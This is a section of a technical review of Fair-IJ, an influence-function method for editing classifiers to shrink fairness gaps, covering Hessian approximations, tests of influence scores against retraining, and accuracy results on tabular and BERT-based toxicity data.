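In *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* (2024), plain dot products tracked ordinary influence scores for fairness well on a small synthetic dataset with two input features. But they failed on Koh and Liang's classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, where leaving the inverse Hessian out of the scores made every training image with the same label as the test image appear helpful, although many were harmful.

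A year before Fair-IJ, Frantar and colleagues published a way to avoid the D × D matrix without assuming that gradients are similar. Their method, M-FAC, stores one vector for each gradient, calculated from all the earlier ones, and gives the same answer as the full recurrence. Singh and Alistarh needed only 100 to 400 gradients. For the 690,000-weight classifier, 400 vectors would take about 1.1 gigabytes, which fits easily on one graphics card. Researchers still use M-FAC, for example in *A Light Bilevel Refinement Aligns Self-Supervised Representations for Stronger Task-Specific Learning* (2026).

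### The accuracy check

Sattigeri and colleagues tested their recurrence, IHVP-WoodFisher, on networks small enough for them to compute the inverse exactly. They generated 10,000 points from a version of "two moons", a synthetic dataset with two input features and two crescent-shaped classes, in which a straight line separates the classes. They trained networks of depth 1, 2 and 3, with five units per hidden layer and fewer than a hundred weights. For one random test point, they compared the training points' influence scores under the exact inverse, the Neumann series and IHVP-WoodFisher. They ran each approximation for 1,000 iterations and averaged the results over ten runs. Before comparing the scores, they rescaled both sets of approximate scores to have the same mean as the exact ones.

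They report that both methods matched the exact scores well. They claim that IHVP-WoodFisher's main advantages are that it needs no second derivatives and no search for a divisor, rather than that it is more accurate.

This is weak evidence that the recurrence approximates the inverse Hessian. The rescaling removes any error in the overall size of the scores, and size determines how far an edit moves the weights. The dataset is also easy, and a network that separates the classes well has small gradients for points far from the boundary. Those points get scores near zero with almost any matrix in place of H⁻¹. Plain dot products might have matched nearly as well, but Sattigeri and colleagues did not include them in the comparison. The data also had no groups, so the check did not cover scores for a gap between groups.

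### Newer ways to compute the product

Much recent work uses EK-FAC, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) presents alongside the Neumann series as a way to scale up influence scores. EK-FAC treats each layer separately. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has about 590,000 weights, so its block of the Hessian has about 350 billion entries. EK-FAC approximates this block with two 768 × 768 matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects the estimated curvatures. EK-FAC is fast, but extra computing time does not make it more accurate.

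Wang and colleagues combined the two approaches in a method called ASTRA. It starts from the EK-FAC answer and improves it with Neumann steps, using EK-FAC's curvature estimates to speed up progress in flat directions. It usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, while the plain series can take thousands. To test it, they retrained networks on random halves of the data and compared the results with the predictions from influence scores. The rank correlation was about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when they averaged scores over several trained networks. On an image network, the averaged scores reached a correlation of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

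A better approximation of the Hessian doesn't necessarily give better influence scores, because the influence formula is itself approximate. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested this on small networks trained on 1,797 images of digits, with about 5,000 retrainings per setting. Scores computed with the exact Hessian or the Gauss-Newton matrix best predicted the effects of retraining, followed by those computed with a layer-by-layer version of the Gauss-Newton matrix, then EK-FAC, then its simpler predecessor K-FAC. All of the methods did worse in deeper networks, and the differences between them shrank as training converged. Hong and colleagues caution that the ranking may not carry over to larger models.

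Koh, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling*, estimated the Hessian from representative examples instead of random ones. On an image classifier, this gave equally good results with about 30% less time and 40% less memory. None of these three studies measured a group gap, so they don't show how much a better solver would improve Fair-IJ.

### Two quantities tuned on the validation set

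Fair-IJ has two settings. The first, k, is the number of points to drop. Its maximum of 2,000 is about 9% of the training data for Adult, 4.5% for ACS Public Coverage and 0.7% for CivilComments. The second is a scaling factor for the inverse-Hessian products, chosen from 0.01, 0.1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10. Sattigeri and colleagues added this factor because the empirical Fisher matrix differs from the Hessian in scale.

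They chose both settings to give the smallest gap on the validation set, without regard to accuracy. They had already used the same set to compute ∇M and, for the tabular data, to choose which version of the base model to keep. Trying every combination gives the owner 280 candidates, and the best of them will tend to look fairer on the validation set than on new people. Only a separate test set gives a reliable measure of the gap.

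Even when the edit includes 1/N, a step length chosen this way may not match leave-out retraining. If the lender in the four-borrower example drops only the highest-scoring borrower, (2, 1), the edit lowers θ by 0.08 times the chosen factor. Of the seven factors, 3 gives the smallest gap, 0.06. Retraining without that borrower gives a gap of 0.167, and a factor of 2 would have come closer to that.

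One could instead set a scaling factor to match the curvature. If u estimates H⁻¹v, then Hu should equal v, and one Hessian-vector product is enough to find the factor c that brings cHu closest to v. Hong and colleagues measure the error of their approximations in a similar way. Sattigeri and colleagues' procedure has no such check, so their edit is better described as a direction computed from the training data, with a step length found by search.

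That direction will lower the gap even if the inverse Hessian is badly wrong. Let P be any symmetric matrix used in place of H⁻¹, for both the scores and the edit. Fair-IJ drops only points for which $-\nabla M^T P g_n$ is positive, and it moves the weights along $P\sum g_n$. To a first approximation, the smooth gap changes by a positive multiple of

$$\nabla M^T P \sum_{n\in S} g_n$$

and every term in this sum is negative. A short enough step therefore always reduces the smooth gap on the validation set, whether P is the exact inverse or the identity matrix. A smaller gap after the edit is thus no evidence that the influence scores were accurate.

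A good estimate of the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, can protect accuracy. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks the weight changes in directions where the training loss rises quickly and enlarges them where it is flat. An edit that uses a poor estimate may reduce the gap between groups just as much but misclassify more people.

### Which weights to edit

For Adult and ACS Public Coverage, Sattigeri and colleagues edited a whole network, with one hidden layer of 100 units. For CivilComments they used BERT, a language network from Google with about 110 million weights, and kept those weights frozen. They trained and edited only a small addition, in one of three forms:

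| Addition to BERT | Approximate number of trained weights |
|---|---|
| A linear classifier on top | 770 |
| A classifier with two hidden layers on top | 690,000 |
| 4, 8 or 10 "trigger tokens", plus a linear classifier | 4,000 to 8,500 |

Trigger tokens are learned vectors that the developer adds to the input of every comment, as if they were extra words.

The main reason to edit so few weights is to save computing time, but a linear classifier's training problem is also convex with the usual loss, so it has no negative curvature and the influence formula's assumptions roughly hold. *IFFair* (2025), which uses influence scores to reweight training data for fairness, calculates them only for a network's last layer for this reason. Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IMU*, do the same for machine unlearning, which aims to remove the effect of chosen examples from a trained model. They argue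 that the lower layers of a well-trained network learn general-purpose features that change little from task to task.

The linear classifier has only about 770 weights, so its owner can compute and invert the exact Hessian instead of using an approximation such as the Neumann series or the WoodFisher recurrence. Computing the Hessian from all 269,038 comments takes roughly 160 billion operations, which a modern graphics card can finish in under a second, and inverting it takes even less computation.

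Editing trigger tokens saves less computing time than one might expect from how few there are. If the edit is to a classifier on top of BERT, the owner can run BERT once, store its outputs and test each candidate edit in moments. Changing the trigger tokens changes BERT's input, so the owner has to run the whole network again for every candidate. Based on Sattigeri and colleagues' timings, this would take about a minute per candidate on the validation set, or almost five hours for all 280 combinations. Training one of these models took them 24 hours.

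Editing only the last layer matches retraining more closely when BERT is frozen, because retraining without some comments would then change only the added weights, and the edit covers all of them. If the owner had trained the whole network on the comments, leaving some out would also change the lower layers, which a last-layer edit leaves unchanged. In both cases, the scores cover only the comments, so they cannot be used to trace a disparity to the text on which BERT was originally trained.

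## Tests of the influence scores

An edit can shrink the gap even when the influence scores are wrong, so the direct test of the scores is to remove training points, retrain, and compare the actual change in the gap with the predicted change. Researchers have done this for single points and for groups of points, mostly on small models. Others have tested whether the records with high scores are the ones that made a classifier biased.

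### Leaving out one point

In *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning*, Qiao, Ding and colleagues trained a logistic regression, removed each training example in turn, retrained, and recorded how much the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities changed. They did the same for the last layer of a small neural network, treating the earlier layers as fixed. They report Pearson and Spearman correlations "close to or equal to 1" between the actual changes and the influence scores. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so a value of 1 means that the scores rank the examples in the same order as the actual changes. The scores were also accurate for equal opportunity, which compares the groups only among people with a positive label.

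Removing one training point from a logistic regression is the easiest case for influence scores. Removing one of N points changes the training loss by only about 1/N, so a straight-line approximation introduces little error. Logistic regression also has a single best set of weights, so any change after retraining comes from the missing point. Retraining a whole network also introduces random variation. Suppose one example changes the gap by 0.0001, and the gap varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, about what Savani and colleagues measured on their bank marketing data. Measuring the example's effect to within 0.0001 would then take about 500,000 training runs with the example and as many without it.

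Correlations also don't depend on scale, so multiplying every score by 20,000 would change neither one. Qiao and colleagues' printed formula for the fairness score omits the factor 1/N, as the Fair-IJ paper's does, and their test could not have detected the omission. Their result is good evidence that influence scores rank single points correctly for a linear classifier, such as the one with 770 weights that Sattigeri and colleagues trained on BERT's outputs. The result assumes an accurate inverse Hessian, so it is not evidence about Fair-IJ's WoodFisher recurrence.

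Qiao and colleagues also used single-point retraining on Adult to compare each example's effect on the gap with its effect on the test loss. The two effects were almost unrelated (Spearman correlation −0.11), and the patterns were similar on a bank marketing dataset, CelebA and a set of toxic comments. An example that widens the gap may therefore help or harm the classifier, and the owner cannot tell which from its gap score. This is a reason to also calculate each example's influence on the validation loss, the second score that Sattigeri and colleagues considered, although they saw no consistent benefit from it.

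### Why the effects of many points do not add up

Fair-IJ drops up to 2,000 points and adds up their estimated effects. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists Fair-IJ among the applications of this approach and shows that the approach can fail even in linear regression, where the true effects have an exact formula.

Part of the error already exists for single points. A point's leverage, h, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly its own label affects the model's prediction for it. It is near 0 for an applicant much like many others and can be near 1 for a very unusual one. As with the four borrowers, the influence formula underestimates the effect of removing a point with high leverage. In linear regression,

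$$\text{true effect} = \frac{\text{influence score}}{1-h}$$

With a leverage of 0.01, the true effect is 1% larger than the score. With a leverage of 0.4, it is 67% larger.

Because leverage differs between points, this error can change how they rank. Hu and colleagues prove that the point with the highest score is not always the one whose removal has the largest effect. They warn that scores can correlate highly with the true effects overall and still mislead for extreme points. Fair-IJ drops only extreme points, so the near-perfect correlations across all examples in the single-point test are less reassuring than they look.

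The leverages in a linear regression add up to the number of weights. If a linear classifier with 770 weights and 269,038 training comments behaves similarly, its average leverage is about 0.003. The classifier with two hidden layers that Sattigeri and colleagues trained on the same comments has about 690,000 weights, more than twice the number of comments. In a linear regression of that size with no penalty on the weights, every point could have a leverage of 1, and the formula would not work. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) reports that influence scores are often imprecise when a model has about as many weights as training points or more. The scores tend to underestimate the effect of removal, even in logistic regression. The paper's rescaled scores need little extra computation and gave significantly better predictions on a range of real datasets.

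In linear regression, dividing each score by 1 − h gives the exact effect of every single removal, but these exact effects still do not add up. Suppose the training data contains nine identical applicants, each with a leverage of 0.1 and an influence score of 1 in some convenient unit. A formula from Hu and colleagues gives the effect of removing several of them:

| Applicants removed | Sum of influence scores | Sum of exact single effects | True effect of removing them together |
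|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.22 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.56 | 10 |
| 9 | 9 | 10 | 90 |

Removing one applicant leaves eight others that constrain the weights in much the same way, but removing all nine leaves very little data to constrain the weights in that direction, so they can move a long way. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. They also describe the opposite, cancellation, in which removing two points has less effect than removing one of them. This can happen when the first removal changes the model so much that the second point, which used to widen the gap, now narrows it.

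Both effects come from one formula. If the gap is a linear function of the weights, leaving out a group S changes it by

$$\nabla M^{T}(X^{T}X)^{-1}X_S^{T}\,(I-P_S)^{-1}\,r_S$$

Here $X$ contains the inputs of all the training points, $X_S$ contains those of the group, and $r_S$ lists the group's errors (prediction minus label). The matrix $P_S$ has the points' leverages on its diagonal. Its other entries are cross-leverages, which measure how strongly one point's label affects the prediction for another. Adding up influence scores amounts to setting $P_S$ to zero. Adding up the points' exact individual effects keeps only the diagonal. A Newton step for the whole group keeps all of $P_S$.

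For Fair-IJ, amplification seems more likely than cancellation, because the method picks points that all push the weights in a direction that widens the gap, so the dropped points tend to reinforce one another. The summed scores will then be too small, as they were for the four borrowers, whose scores summed to half the true change. Fair-IJ's scaling factor could correct this only by chance, since Sattigeri and colleagues did not choose it to match retraining.

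Hu and colleagues also studied an adaptive procedure that removes the most influential point, refits the model, recalculates the scores, and repeats. They compared it with ranking the points once, using a regression for the strength of concrete, a logistic regression and a small network for handwritten digits. The adaptive procedure found groups with a larger effect at every group size they tried. It cannot undo a bad first removal, so it can still fail when the most influential group is a cluster of similar points. It also needs one refit for each dropped point, or 2,000 for the largest group in Fair-IJ's experiments. That many refits may be practical for a linear classifier on stored BERT outputs, but an owner who can refit that easily could retrain without the dropped points instead of editing the weights.

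### Retraining without whole groups

Heo and colleagues tested summed influence scores on six combinations of dataset and model, ranging from logistic regression on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to ResNet-9, a small image network. Earlier work had found that the effect of removing a group of similar examples is hard to estimate, so they formed such groups and retrained from scratch without each one. The rank correlation between the summed scores and the actual change in test loss was strong on MNIST but close to zero for the harder combinations. Adding a term for the interaction between examples raised the correlation by up to 0.67 and gave the best result in all six cases.

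The interaction term corrects only one of the edit's two approximations. It allows for the curvature of the quantity being predicted, in this case the test loss, but still assumes that the weights move in a straight line. If the gap is linear in the weights, the term is zero. An earlier method by Basu, You and Feizi (2020) corrects the movement of the weights instead, but Heo and colleagues found it unstable in the same experiments. It is also unclear how much their interaction term would help with a group gap. Loss usually curves upward around a good classifier, so similar examples interact fairly predictably, but the smooth gap is the difference between two averages, and its curvature can have either sign.

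The same paper also tests groups picked by ranking individual scores, as Fair-IJ does. Heo and colleagues chose 5% of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. The model's average score over seven tasks was 57.3 with the examples that had the best individual scores, 63.0 with a random selection, and 66.9 with a selection that accounted for interactions between examples. In a smaller experiment on MNIST, the top-scoring examples came from only a few of the ten digits. These experiments added data instead of removing it, but they suggest that top-ranked points tend to resemble one another. The points Fair-IJ drops are probably alike in the same way, which would make the sum of their scores a less accurate estimate of their combined effect than it would be for a random group.

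Hu and colleagues raise a related objection to a common test of influence scores, in which researchers retrain on many random subsets of the data and correlate the results with summed scores. A method can do well on this test because it fits the assumption that effects add up, even if that assumption is wrong. Wang and colleagues used a test of this kind for ASTRA, so their correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 may not hold for groups of points that an owner selects for their high scores. Qiao and colleagues, whose single-point estimates were nearly perfect, also suspect that errors accumulate over many points, and that this is why their edits sometimes lost a little accuracy on larger datasets.

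None of these studies retrained without a set of points chosen for its effect on a disparity. Fair-IJ dropped such sets, but Sattigeri and colleagues report no retraining without them. Their networks for Adult and ACS Public Coverage have only one hidden layer, so the experiment would have taken little compute. They could have trained a few dozen networks on all of the data and a few dozen without the dropped points, then compared the average gaps with the gap after the edit. Their claim that the edit approximates such retraining is supported only by the theory and a check on the two-moons data, which contains no groups.

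### Deep networks

Doubts about influence scores for deep networks are older than Fair-IJ. Basu, Pope and Feizi gave their 2021 paper the title *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, cite it among the work that found large differences between influence estimates and actual retraining. In 2022, Bae, Ng and colleagues followed with *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* They found that the estimates used in practice are closer to something other than leave-out retraining, which they named the proximal Bregman response function. For a group S, it gives the weights that minimize

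$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} D\big(f_\theta(x_m),\,f_{\hat\theta}(x_m)\big)\;-\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n\in S}\ell_n(\theta)\;+\;\frac{\delta}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term measures how far the network's outputs on the training data have moved from the original ones. The second rewards a higher loss on the dropped points, and the third penalizes changes to the weights, where δ is a small constant.

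This objective reasonably describes what an owner might want from an edit, which is to reduce the effect of certain examples and change everything else as little as possible. Retraining doesn't limit other changes in this way, so a network that never saw the dropped comments could end up with quite different weights and might also treat unrelated comments differently. Even a perfect influence estimate for a deep network may therefore not support the claim that the edited classifier behaves as if the worst examples had never been in the data.

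Choi and colleagues compared summed scores with this response instead of with retraining. They removed random groups of training examples and predicted the change in loss on individual test images. The groups made up 30% of the data for a logistic regression that tells dogs from fish, 10% for a network that classifies digits and 1% for ResNet-9. The sums ranked the groups accurately but predicted the size of the changes less accurately. Multiplying each sum by a factor calculated for that group improved the predictions in all three settings.

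Splitting each group into two clusters with separate factors improved the predictions a little more. R², which measures how closely the predicted changes match the actual ones (1 is perfect), rose from 0.891 to 0.945 for the dog and fish classifier and from 0.965 to 0.975 for ResNet-9. The two clusters often had quite different effects, which a single sum over the whole group hides. In one group of digits, leaving out the first cluster and leaving out the second moved the loss on several digits in opposite directions.

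Summed scores did much better here than in the experiments by Heo and colleagues, probably because the groups were random and the response function stays close to the original network. Interactions matter less in a random mixture of examples than in a group of similar ones, and retraining from scratch can lead to a different network. Fair-IJ is closer to the harder case of similar examples and retraining, since it selects its points by score and Sattigeri and colleagues interpret the result as retraining.

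Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, also ran a controlled test on language models to check whether the training sentences with the highest scores are relevant to what a model has learned. They trained GPT-2-type models on the full training text and on the same text with sentences of a particular grammatical pattern removed, such as "there are few cars". They kept only the test sentences that the model trained on the full text got right and the other got wrong, so that the first model must have learned the pattern from the removed sentences. For each test sentence, they then scored about five million training sentences and counted how many of the top ten contained the pattern.

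| What the model had learned | Highest share of the top ten with the relevant content |
|---|---|
| "There are few", "there are many" and similar | 86% |
| Word order in questions; words such as "any" and "anymore" | 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns such as "himself" | 30% |
| Facts, from a mixed collection of texts | 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | 26% |

A keyword search found the reflexive pronouns every time, but many of the other high-scoring sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it may help a model match "himself" with "boy". A high influence score that looks wrong can therefore point to real evidence that a search for the obvious pattern would miss.

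Sindlinger and colleagues tested three ways of handling the Hessian, and the one that leaves it out was consistently the weakest. Fair-IJ's scores may also be weak, because its recurrence, as printed, barely uses the Hessian. This evidence is indirect, since their scores measured influence on the loss for a sentence instead of on a group gap. They also trained only one model of each kind.

### Whether high-scoring points are biased records

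An owner who reads the list of dropped points may mistake it for a list of prejudiced decisions. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, tested whether influence scores can find wrong labels. They took 11,791 images of fours and nines from MNIST and relabelled 20% of the nines as fours. They trained a small network on these images and scored each one by its average effect on the loss for misclassified test images. With a suitable threshold, they flagged almost 90% of the changed labels and only 0.40% of the others. At these rates, about 96% of the flagged images had changed labels, which is accurate enough to help someone checking the data by hand.

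The method worked less well on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative. They then trained ResNet18, a deeper network, and calculated the Hessian only for its last layer. Images with changed labels still had higher scores on average, but their scores overlapped much more with those of correctly labeled images. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had changed labels. This is weak evidence, although they consider it meaningful. If 20% of all the training labels were wrong, ten randomly chosen images would include at least three with wrong labels about a third of the time. The true share was lower because they changed only positive labels, so chance would produce this result somewhat less often.

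In both experiments the researchers chose which labels to change by class, not by demographic group, and left the test labels unchanged. A company with biased records has a harder problem. If annotators were too quick to call comments about Muslims toxic, they probably made the same mistake in the validation set. The equalized odds gap is calculated as if those labels were correct, so a classifier that reproduces the annotators' bias can have a small gap, and the influence scores will not identify the mistakes. The demographic parity gap would show the disparity, but accurate records that reflect a real difference between the groups would also get high scores.

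Another approach is to look for training examples that contradict a misleading pattern. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2024) used a dataset of faces in which most young people are women and most old people are men. A network trained on it may judge age by gender. Photographs of young men and old women are the most valuable for correcting this, so Jung and colleagues tried to find them with self-influence, a standard way to find mislabeled examples. Self-influence estimates how much the loss on an example would rise if the network had been trained without that example. On this dataset and three others with different misleading patterns, usually fewer than 25% of the examples it picked out contradicted the pattern.

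Jung and colleagues explain that a mislabeled example contradicts everything the network has learned, while a photograph of a young man still shows the signs of youth that the network partly relies on. They got better results by calculating the scores after only five passes through the data, when the network had learned the misleading pattern but little else. They also used a loss function that emphasizes easy examples, which made the network more biased and the exceptions easier to spot.

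An example can therefore be influential because its label is wrong or because its label is correct but defies a stereotype. Deleting correctly labeled examples that defy a stereotype would make the classifier more biased. Fair-IJ's scores are less prone to this mistake than self-influence because they have a sign. An example that narrows the gap should get a negative score, and Fair-IJ would keep it. This only works if the estimated sign is correct, and an error would do the most harm for rare examples, which tend to have high leverage.

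### Manipulated scores

Influence scores also depend on the honesty of whoever trained the model. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (*Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, 2024) showed that a dishonest trainer can supply a base model that is as accurate on test data as an honestly trained one but has different influence scores. They tested this on the Adult and German credit datasets and on COMPAS, which concerns criminal defendants. They then applied an existing fairness method that uses the scores to weight the training points and trains a new classifier. Manipulating the scores barely changed the new classifiers' accuracy but increased their demographic parity gaps by up to 16%.

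By altering the base model, Yadav and colleagues could move a randomly chosen training example to the top of the influence ranking in 64% to 88% of cases on three image datasets, while losing at most 3% accuracy. Someone who checks only the model's accuracy would not notice the change. The risk is greatest when the people who rely on the scores did not train the model, as when an outside auditor uses them to work out which data supplier caused a disparity. Data suppliers can exploit the scores as well. Rubinstein and Hopkins describe a simple kind of harmful training data that ordinary influence scores fail to detect but their rescaled scores do.

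Yadav and colleagues suggest two defenses. A trainer could provide a cryptographic proof of honest training, or an auditor could check that the model is at a minimum of the training loss, as the influence formula assumes. An auditor with the training data can easily do the second check by adding up the gradients, including the gradient of any penalty on the size of the weights.

These tests did not include an edit such as Fair-IJ. The classifier's owner can directly measure the edited classifier's accuracy and the gap between groups, so a bad result would be visible even if the scores were unreliable. The owner cannot check the list of dropped points in the same way, so the list alone is not enough reason to blame a particular annotator or data supplier for the disparity.

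## What the edit costs in accuracy

The trained weights already fit the data best, so an edit that shrinks the gap will usually worsen the fit. A small edit should worsen it very little, though, because the gradient of the training loss is zero at the base model. The influence formula relies on the same condition.

### The predicted cost

Let δ be the change in the weights. To a first approximation, the smooth gap changes by ∇Mᵀδ, in proportion to the size of the edit. The training loss has no slope at its minimum, so only its curvature contributes to the change:

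$$L(\hat\theta+\delta) - L(\hat\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{T}H\,\delta$$

Doubling δ quadruples the accuracy loss. Making half of an edit achieves half of the reduction in the gap with a quarter of the accuracy loss. Closing the last part of the gap reduces accuracy the most, with the final 10% accounting for 19% of the total loss.

For the four borrowers of section 2, the loss has a curvature of 5 and the edit moves θ by −0.15, so by the formula the average loss should rise by ½ × 5 × 0.15² = 0.05625. Multiplied by four borrowers, this is 0.225, which is exactly the rise in total squared error from 1.10 to 1.325. Half the edit would leave a gap of 0.225 instead of 0.15, but would raise the total error only to 1.156.

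The direction of the edit matters as much as its size. Of all the edits that lower the smooth gap by an amount c, the cheapest is

$$\delta = -\,\frac{c}{\nabla M^{T}H^{-1}\nabla M}\;H^{-1}\nabla M \qquad\text{with a cost of}\qquad \frac{c^{2}}{2\,\nabla M^{T}H^{-1}\nabla M}$$

This edit moves the weights against r = H⁻¹∇M, the vector that Fair-IJ computes to score the training points. An owner who doesn't need to know which points contribute to the disparity could therefore skip the scoring and move the weights along −r. Fair-IJ moves them along the sum of $H^{-1}g_n$ over the dropped points. That direction generally differs from −r, and moving along it loses more accuracy for the same reduction in disparity.

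An edit that ignores the curvature can raise the loss more than necessary. Suppose ∇M is (1, 1) and the curvatures in the two directions are 4 and 0.4. Lowering the gap by 0.1 along the direction that raises the loss least adds 0.0018 to the loss. Moving both weights equally, as if the curvatures were the same, adds 0.0055, three times as much. The recurrence printed in the Fair-IJ paper barely uses the Hessian, so software that follows it may add this kind of avoidable loss.

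### Where the prediction breaks down

The formula keeps only the first two terms of an expansion around the trained weights, so it becomes less accurate as the edit gets larger, and it can greatly underestimate or overestimate the increase in loss. Suppose 90% of applicants repay, and a classifier with one weight gives everyone a probability of 0.90. Lowering that probability to 0.50 raises the average logarithmic loss by 0.37, while the formula predicts 0.22. Moving the weight equally far in the other direction, to a probability of 0.988, raises the loss by only 0.13, while the formula again predicts 0.22.

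The formula also describes only the training loss, while the owner cares about new cases. The validation loss has its minimum at slightly different weights, so its gradient at the base model is not exactly zero. This adds a positive or negative term, proportional to the edit, to the change in validation loss. A small edit may therefore improve the validation loss, and halving an edit does not necessarily quarter the change in loss. The training loss has a similar term if training stopped early. Sattigeri and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best on the validation set during 100 passes through the data, so their base models were not necessarily at a minimum of the training loss.

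Unlike loss, accuracy changes only when someone's predicted probability crosses the threshold. The first people to cross have probabilities close to 0.5. If the probabilities are well calibrated, the classifier is right about half of these people, so reversing its predictions for them barely changes the number of errors. Plain accuracy should therefore also fall slowly at first.

This argument does not carry over to balanced accuracy. When 8% of comments are toxic, catching one toxic comment adds as much to balanced accuracy as wrongly flagging 11.5 harmless ones takes away. Flagging a comment therefore improves the expected score whenever the comment has more than an 8% chance of being toxic. A program with the usual 50% threshold flags far too few comments to maximize balanced accuracy, so an edit can raise the score just by making the program flag more, or lower it by making it flag fewer.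 Even for a tiny edit, the change in score is proportional to the size of the edit. Balanced accuracy is the only accuracy figure that Sattigeri and colleagues give for toxic comments, so their results don't directly test the quadratic formula.

### Trials on income and health insurance

Sattigeri and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on each of two datasets, Adult and ACS Public Coverage. They edited each network and compared it with the unedited version on a separate test set of 12,661 people for Adult and 32,471 for Public Coverage. They did this ten times for each dataset with new random splits, although Adult's test set stayed the same.

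The most striking results are for demographic parity after an edit that counters the 500 training points with the highest influence scores. On test data that the method had not used, the gap fell from 0.18 to 0.01 for Adult, from 0.22 to 0.01 for Public Coverage, and from 0.17 to 0.03 for CivilComments.

The 500 points are 2.3% of the training data for Adult, 1.1% for Public Coverage and 0.2% for CivilComments. Sattigeri and colleagues tuned the size of the edit on the validation set, so it may have moved the weights much further than retraining without those points would. The results therefore don't show that so few points cause nearly all of the disparity.

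The accuracy of the edited networks is shown only as points on graphs, and the loss is described as not substantial. That is plausible, but a few percentage points can be a large part of what these classifiers gain over predicting the same outcome for everyone. Predicting a low income for everyone in Adult is already about 76% accurate, and the simple model that Ding and colleagues tested reached 85%. Losing two points would erase more than a fifth of that gain. Adult also tends to understate how much accuracy is lost by closing a gap between groups, so Public Coverage is the better guide of the two datasets.

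### Trials on toxic comments with BERT

The CivilComments figures are more informative. Sattigeri and colleagues split the comments into two groups, those marked as mentioning Muslims and all others. They trained each addition to the frozen BERT network with five random seeds, and made one edit for each of the two gaps. The table gives averages on 133,782 test comments, with standard deviations over the five seeds.

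| Addition to BERT | Gap the edit targets | Gap before | Gap after | Balanced accuracy before | Balanced accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Parity | 0.246 ± 0.011 | 0.011 ± 0.004 | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 57.1 ± 0.2 |
| Linear classifier | Odds | 0.314 ± 0.026 | 0.125 ± 0.011 | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 58.6 ± 0.2 |
| Two hidden layers | Parity | 0.261 ± 0.003 | 0.008 ± 0.004 | 59.3 ± 0.0 | 58.6 ± 0.2 |
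| Two hidden layers | Odds | 0.326 ± 0.006 | 0.126 ± 0.011 | 59.3 ± 0.0 | 59.8 ± 0.3 |
| 4 trigger tokens | Parity | 0.268 ± 0.037 | 0.042 ± 0.060 | 57.5 ± 0.8 | 55.2 ± 1.2 |
| 4 trigger tokens | Odds | 0.360 ± 0.090 | 0.102 ± 0.035 | 57.5 ± 0.8 | 56.0 ± 0.9 |
| 8 trigger tokens | Parity | 0.254 ± 0.032 | 0.071 ± 0.069 | 58.2 ± 0.2 | 56.4 ± 0.5 |
| 8 trigger tokens | Odds | 0.317 ± 0.060 | 0.113 ± 0.040 | 58.2 ± 0.2 | 56.5 ± 0.7 |
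| 10 trigger tokens | Parity | 0.234 ± 0.043 | 0.089 ± 0.056 | 58.3 ± 0.8 | 56.6 ± 1.3 |
| 10 trigger tokens | Odds | 0.348 ± 0.070 | 0.110 ± 0.045 | 58.3 ± 0.8 | 57.2 ± 1.5 |

With a linear classifier, the parity edit removes 96% of the gap between groups, more than any retrained alternative in the same trials. It also lowers balanced accuracy by 1.3 points, which is several times the variation between seeds and 15% of the classifier's margin over chance. With two hidden layers, the edit lowers balanced accuracy by 0.7 points, or 8% of the margin.

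The equalized odds edit does not lower balanced accuracy for either classifier. Balanced accuracy rises by 0.2 points for the linear classifier, which is within the noise, and by 0.5 points for the one with hidden layers. The table in the paper's main text probably contains a mistake that makes the linear classifier's gain look larger. It gives the base model's balanced accuracy as 57.3 in the equalized odds column and 58.4 in the parity column, but a base model has only one balanced accuracy, and the appendix gives 58.4 for both.

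The edit may reduce accuracy so little for several reasons. It closes only about 60% of the gap, which should lose about 36% as much accuracy as closing all of it if the loss grows with the square of the share closed. Equalized odds also conflicts less with accuracy than demographic parity does, since a perfect classifier satisfies it. The edited classifier may also just flag more comments, which tends to raise balanced accuracy. The published figures aren't enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

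Trigger tokens do worse. The edits lower accuracy by 1.1 to 2.3 points, and the parity edits leave larger gaps on average. They are also unreliable. With 4 tokens, the remaining parity gap averages 0.042 across five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.060. Because a gap can't be negative, these figures imply that at least one run still had a gap of about 0.11 or more. The same is true with 8 and 10 tokens. An owner editing a single model could easily get a gap that large.

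This is a little surprising, because each of these models also contains a linear classifier. An edit could change only that classifier and leave the tokens alone, an approach that worked well in the simpler model. The best available edit should therefore lose about the same amount of accuracy as it did there, or less. The problem is probably the edit itself. Trigger tokens affect the comment's representation through every layer of BERT, so a linear approximation may hold only for very small changes to them.

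### The same trials with T5

Sattigeri and colleagues repeated the trigger-token experiment with T5, a much larger language model from Google. They report the results without standard deviations and say they show "similar trends". The gaps shrink in much the same way, but the size of the accuracy loss is very different.

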